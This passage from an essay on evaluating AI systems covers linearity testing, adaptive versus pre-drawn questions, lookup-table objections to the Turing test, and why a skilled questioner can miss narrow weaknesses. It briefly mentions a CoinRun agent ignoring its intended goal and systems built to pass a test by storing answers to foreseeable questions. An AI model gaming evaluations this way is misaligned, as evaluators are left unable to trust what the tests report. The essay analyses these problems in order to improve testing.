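This bound drops to zero when δ reaches one half, so it doesn't guarantee that the test catches functions that are far from linear. *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) proves that the probability of failure is also at least the smaller of δ/2 and 1/6. The proof defines a new function whose value at x is the most common value of f(x + y) − f(y) over all inputs y. If f rarely fails the test, this new function is linear and agrees with f on nearly all inputs.

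If a program is wrong on at least 1% of inputs, 101 rounds will expose it with at least 95% probability. That takes 303 answers, even if there are 10^1000 possible inputs. The rule lets the tester work without an answer key, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions, because a tester with a key could do the same with 299 random ones.

The rule also allows conclusions about particular inputs that no one has tested. The system described earlier got every product of two single-digit numbers wrong and everything else right. A tester can still use it to find 7 × 8 by asking for 61 × 8 and 54 × 8 and subtracting 432 from 488. Similarly, f(1 + y) − f(y) gives the price of one bottle, which determines the cost of any number of them. Random sampling can estimate how often a program is right, but it can't supply these answers.

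These conclusions depend on knowing what kind of function the program should compute. The test shows only that f is close to some linear function, so a program that charges 16 per bottle when the correct price is 17 passes until someone checks the price of one bottle. If the shop gives a discount on orders of more than 40 bottles, a correct program can fail, because 31 bottles and 12 bottles bought separately should cost more than 43 bought together.

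### What follow-up questions add

No question in the linearity test depends on an earlier answer, so a tester could draw all 303 in advance and keep them secret. Shieber's calculation also assumes that the judge picks her conversations independently at random. In both cases, the protection against stored answers comes from unpredictable questions, which a generator with enough variety can supply too.

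Choosing each question based on earlier answers can also greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose a system can add numbers up to some length but no further, and the limit could be anywhere up to about a million digits. A questioner can start with half a million digits, move up or down by a quarter of a million depending on the result, and find the limit in about 20 questions by halving the step each time. A list written beforehand would need about a million questions to find it.

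If a questioner chooses each question based on whether the earlier answers were right or wrong, 20 turns allow at most 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, possible questions. A list of all of them would provide the same information, as long as earlier questions don't affect the system's answers. But writing that list requires thinking of every follow-up in advance, and people often think of a good question only after a surprising answer. Researchers studying CoinRun had already seen the agent ignore the coin, so they built a level with an end wall that it could walk through.

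The saving also depends on failures following a known pattern. The halving search assumes that a system that fails at one length fails at every greater length. If a system fails at 300 digits but succeeds at 400, the search can miss the failure.

### What the questioner has to know already

In practice, no judge draws her conversations at random from all possible ones. Shieber points out that a judge who builds on earlier answers can, in theory, make errors far less likely than his formula implies. But she can also do worse than random selection if she stays with subjects she knows.

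This hardly matters against a lookup table, since any real table would be missing almost every possible conversation, but it matters much more for a system that is good at most things. A system that fails on 1% of exchanges will get through 50 random ones without a failure about 60% of the time. If its failures all concern partial refunds on discounted invoices, and the judge has never heard of these, she won't find a failure no matter how many questions she asks. The crowdworkers who wrote adversarial items could likewise report only the errors they thought to look for.

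Block suggests a simpler machine with a small number of stored conversations and some tricks from ELIZA, a 1960s program that picked out words such as "father" and replied with stock questions. The machine would only have to do as well as most people, who misread sentences and get bored. Drew McDermott, in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), insists that the philosophical argument must use a complete table and not "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That rule is reasonable for Block's thought experiment, but a tester is more likely to meet a system that combines memory with methods that work only on familiar problems.

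To draw conclusions about an open-ended capability, a tester needs a counterpart to the linearity rule. Some tasks have partial rules. For example, the totals of two invoices without discounts must add up to the total of a single invoice with all the same lines, so the company could use this to check a system without an answer key. But a system that counts every refund as a sale would pass, because its wrong totals also add up. No known rule lets a tester work out performance on sonnets, sums or chess from performance on the other two.

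Those who think a skilled questioner is enough rely on a looser kind of structure, the tendency of abilities to go together. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Shieber quotes, considers Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking". He assumes that nothing could pass it without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. James Moor argued in the 1970s that passing is good evidence of intelligence, though not proof. Douglas Stalker replied that a pass is better explained by the machine following a particular computational procedure.

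Dennett's assumption works well for people. Someone who can discuss a sonnet and play chess can nearly always count change. The assumption is less safe for language models, as GPT-4o's failure to replace "dog" with "cat" illustrates. Their abilities are somewhat correlated, but a tester can't assume a new model has no unusual weakness.

Developers can also prepare for a skilled questioner. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the first system to pass will lack whatever the test is meant to measure, because its designers will have built it to pass the test. A commenter replies that the huge number of possible conversations favours the questioner, but adds that designers can foresee any decisive question and store an answer to it. A questioner who relies on a few favourite questions therefore gives developers a short list to train on.

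A questioner also can't easily pass on what she learns. Shieber notes that a transcript proves little to anyone else, because readers can't tell whether her questions were unpredictable or kept to subjects the machine's designers had prepared. Readers who doubt the result can question the machine themselves, but they too will ask only about what occurs to them.
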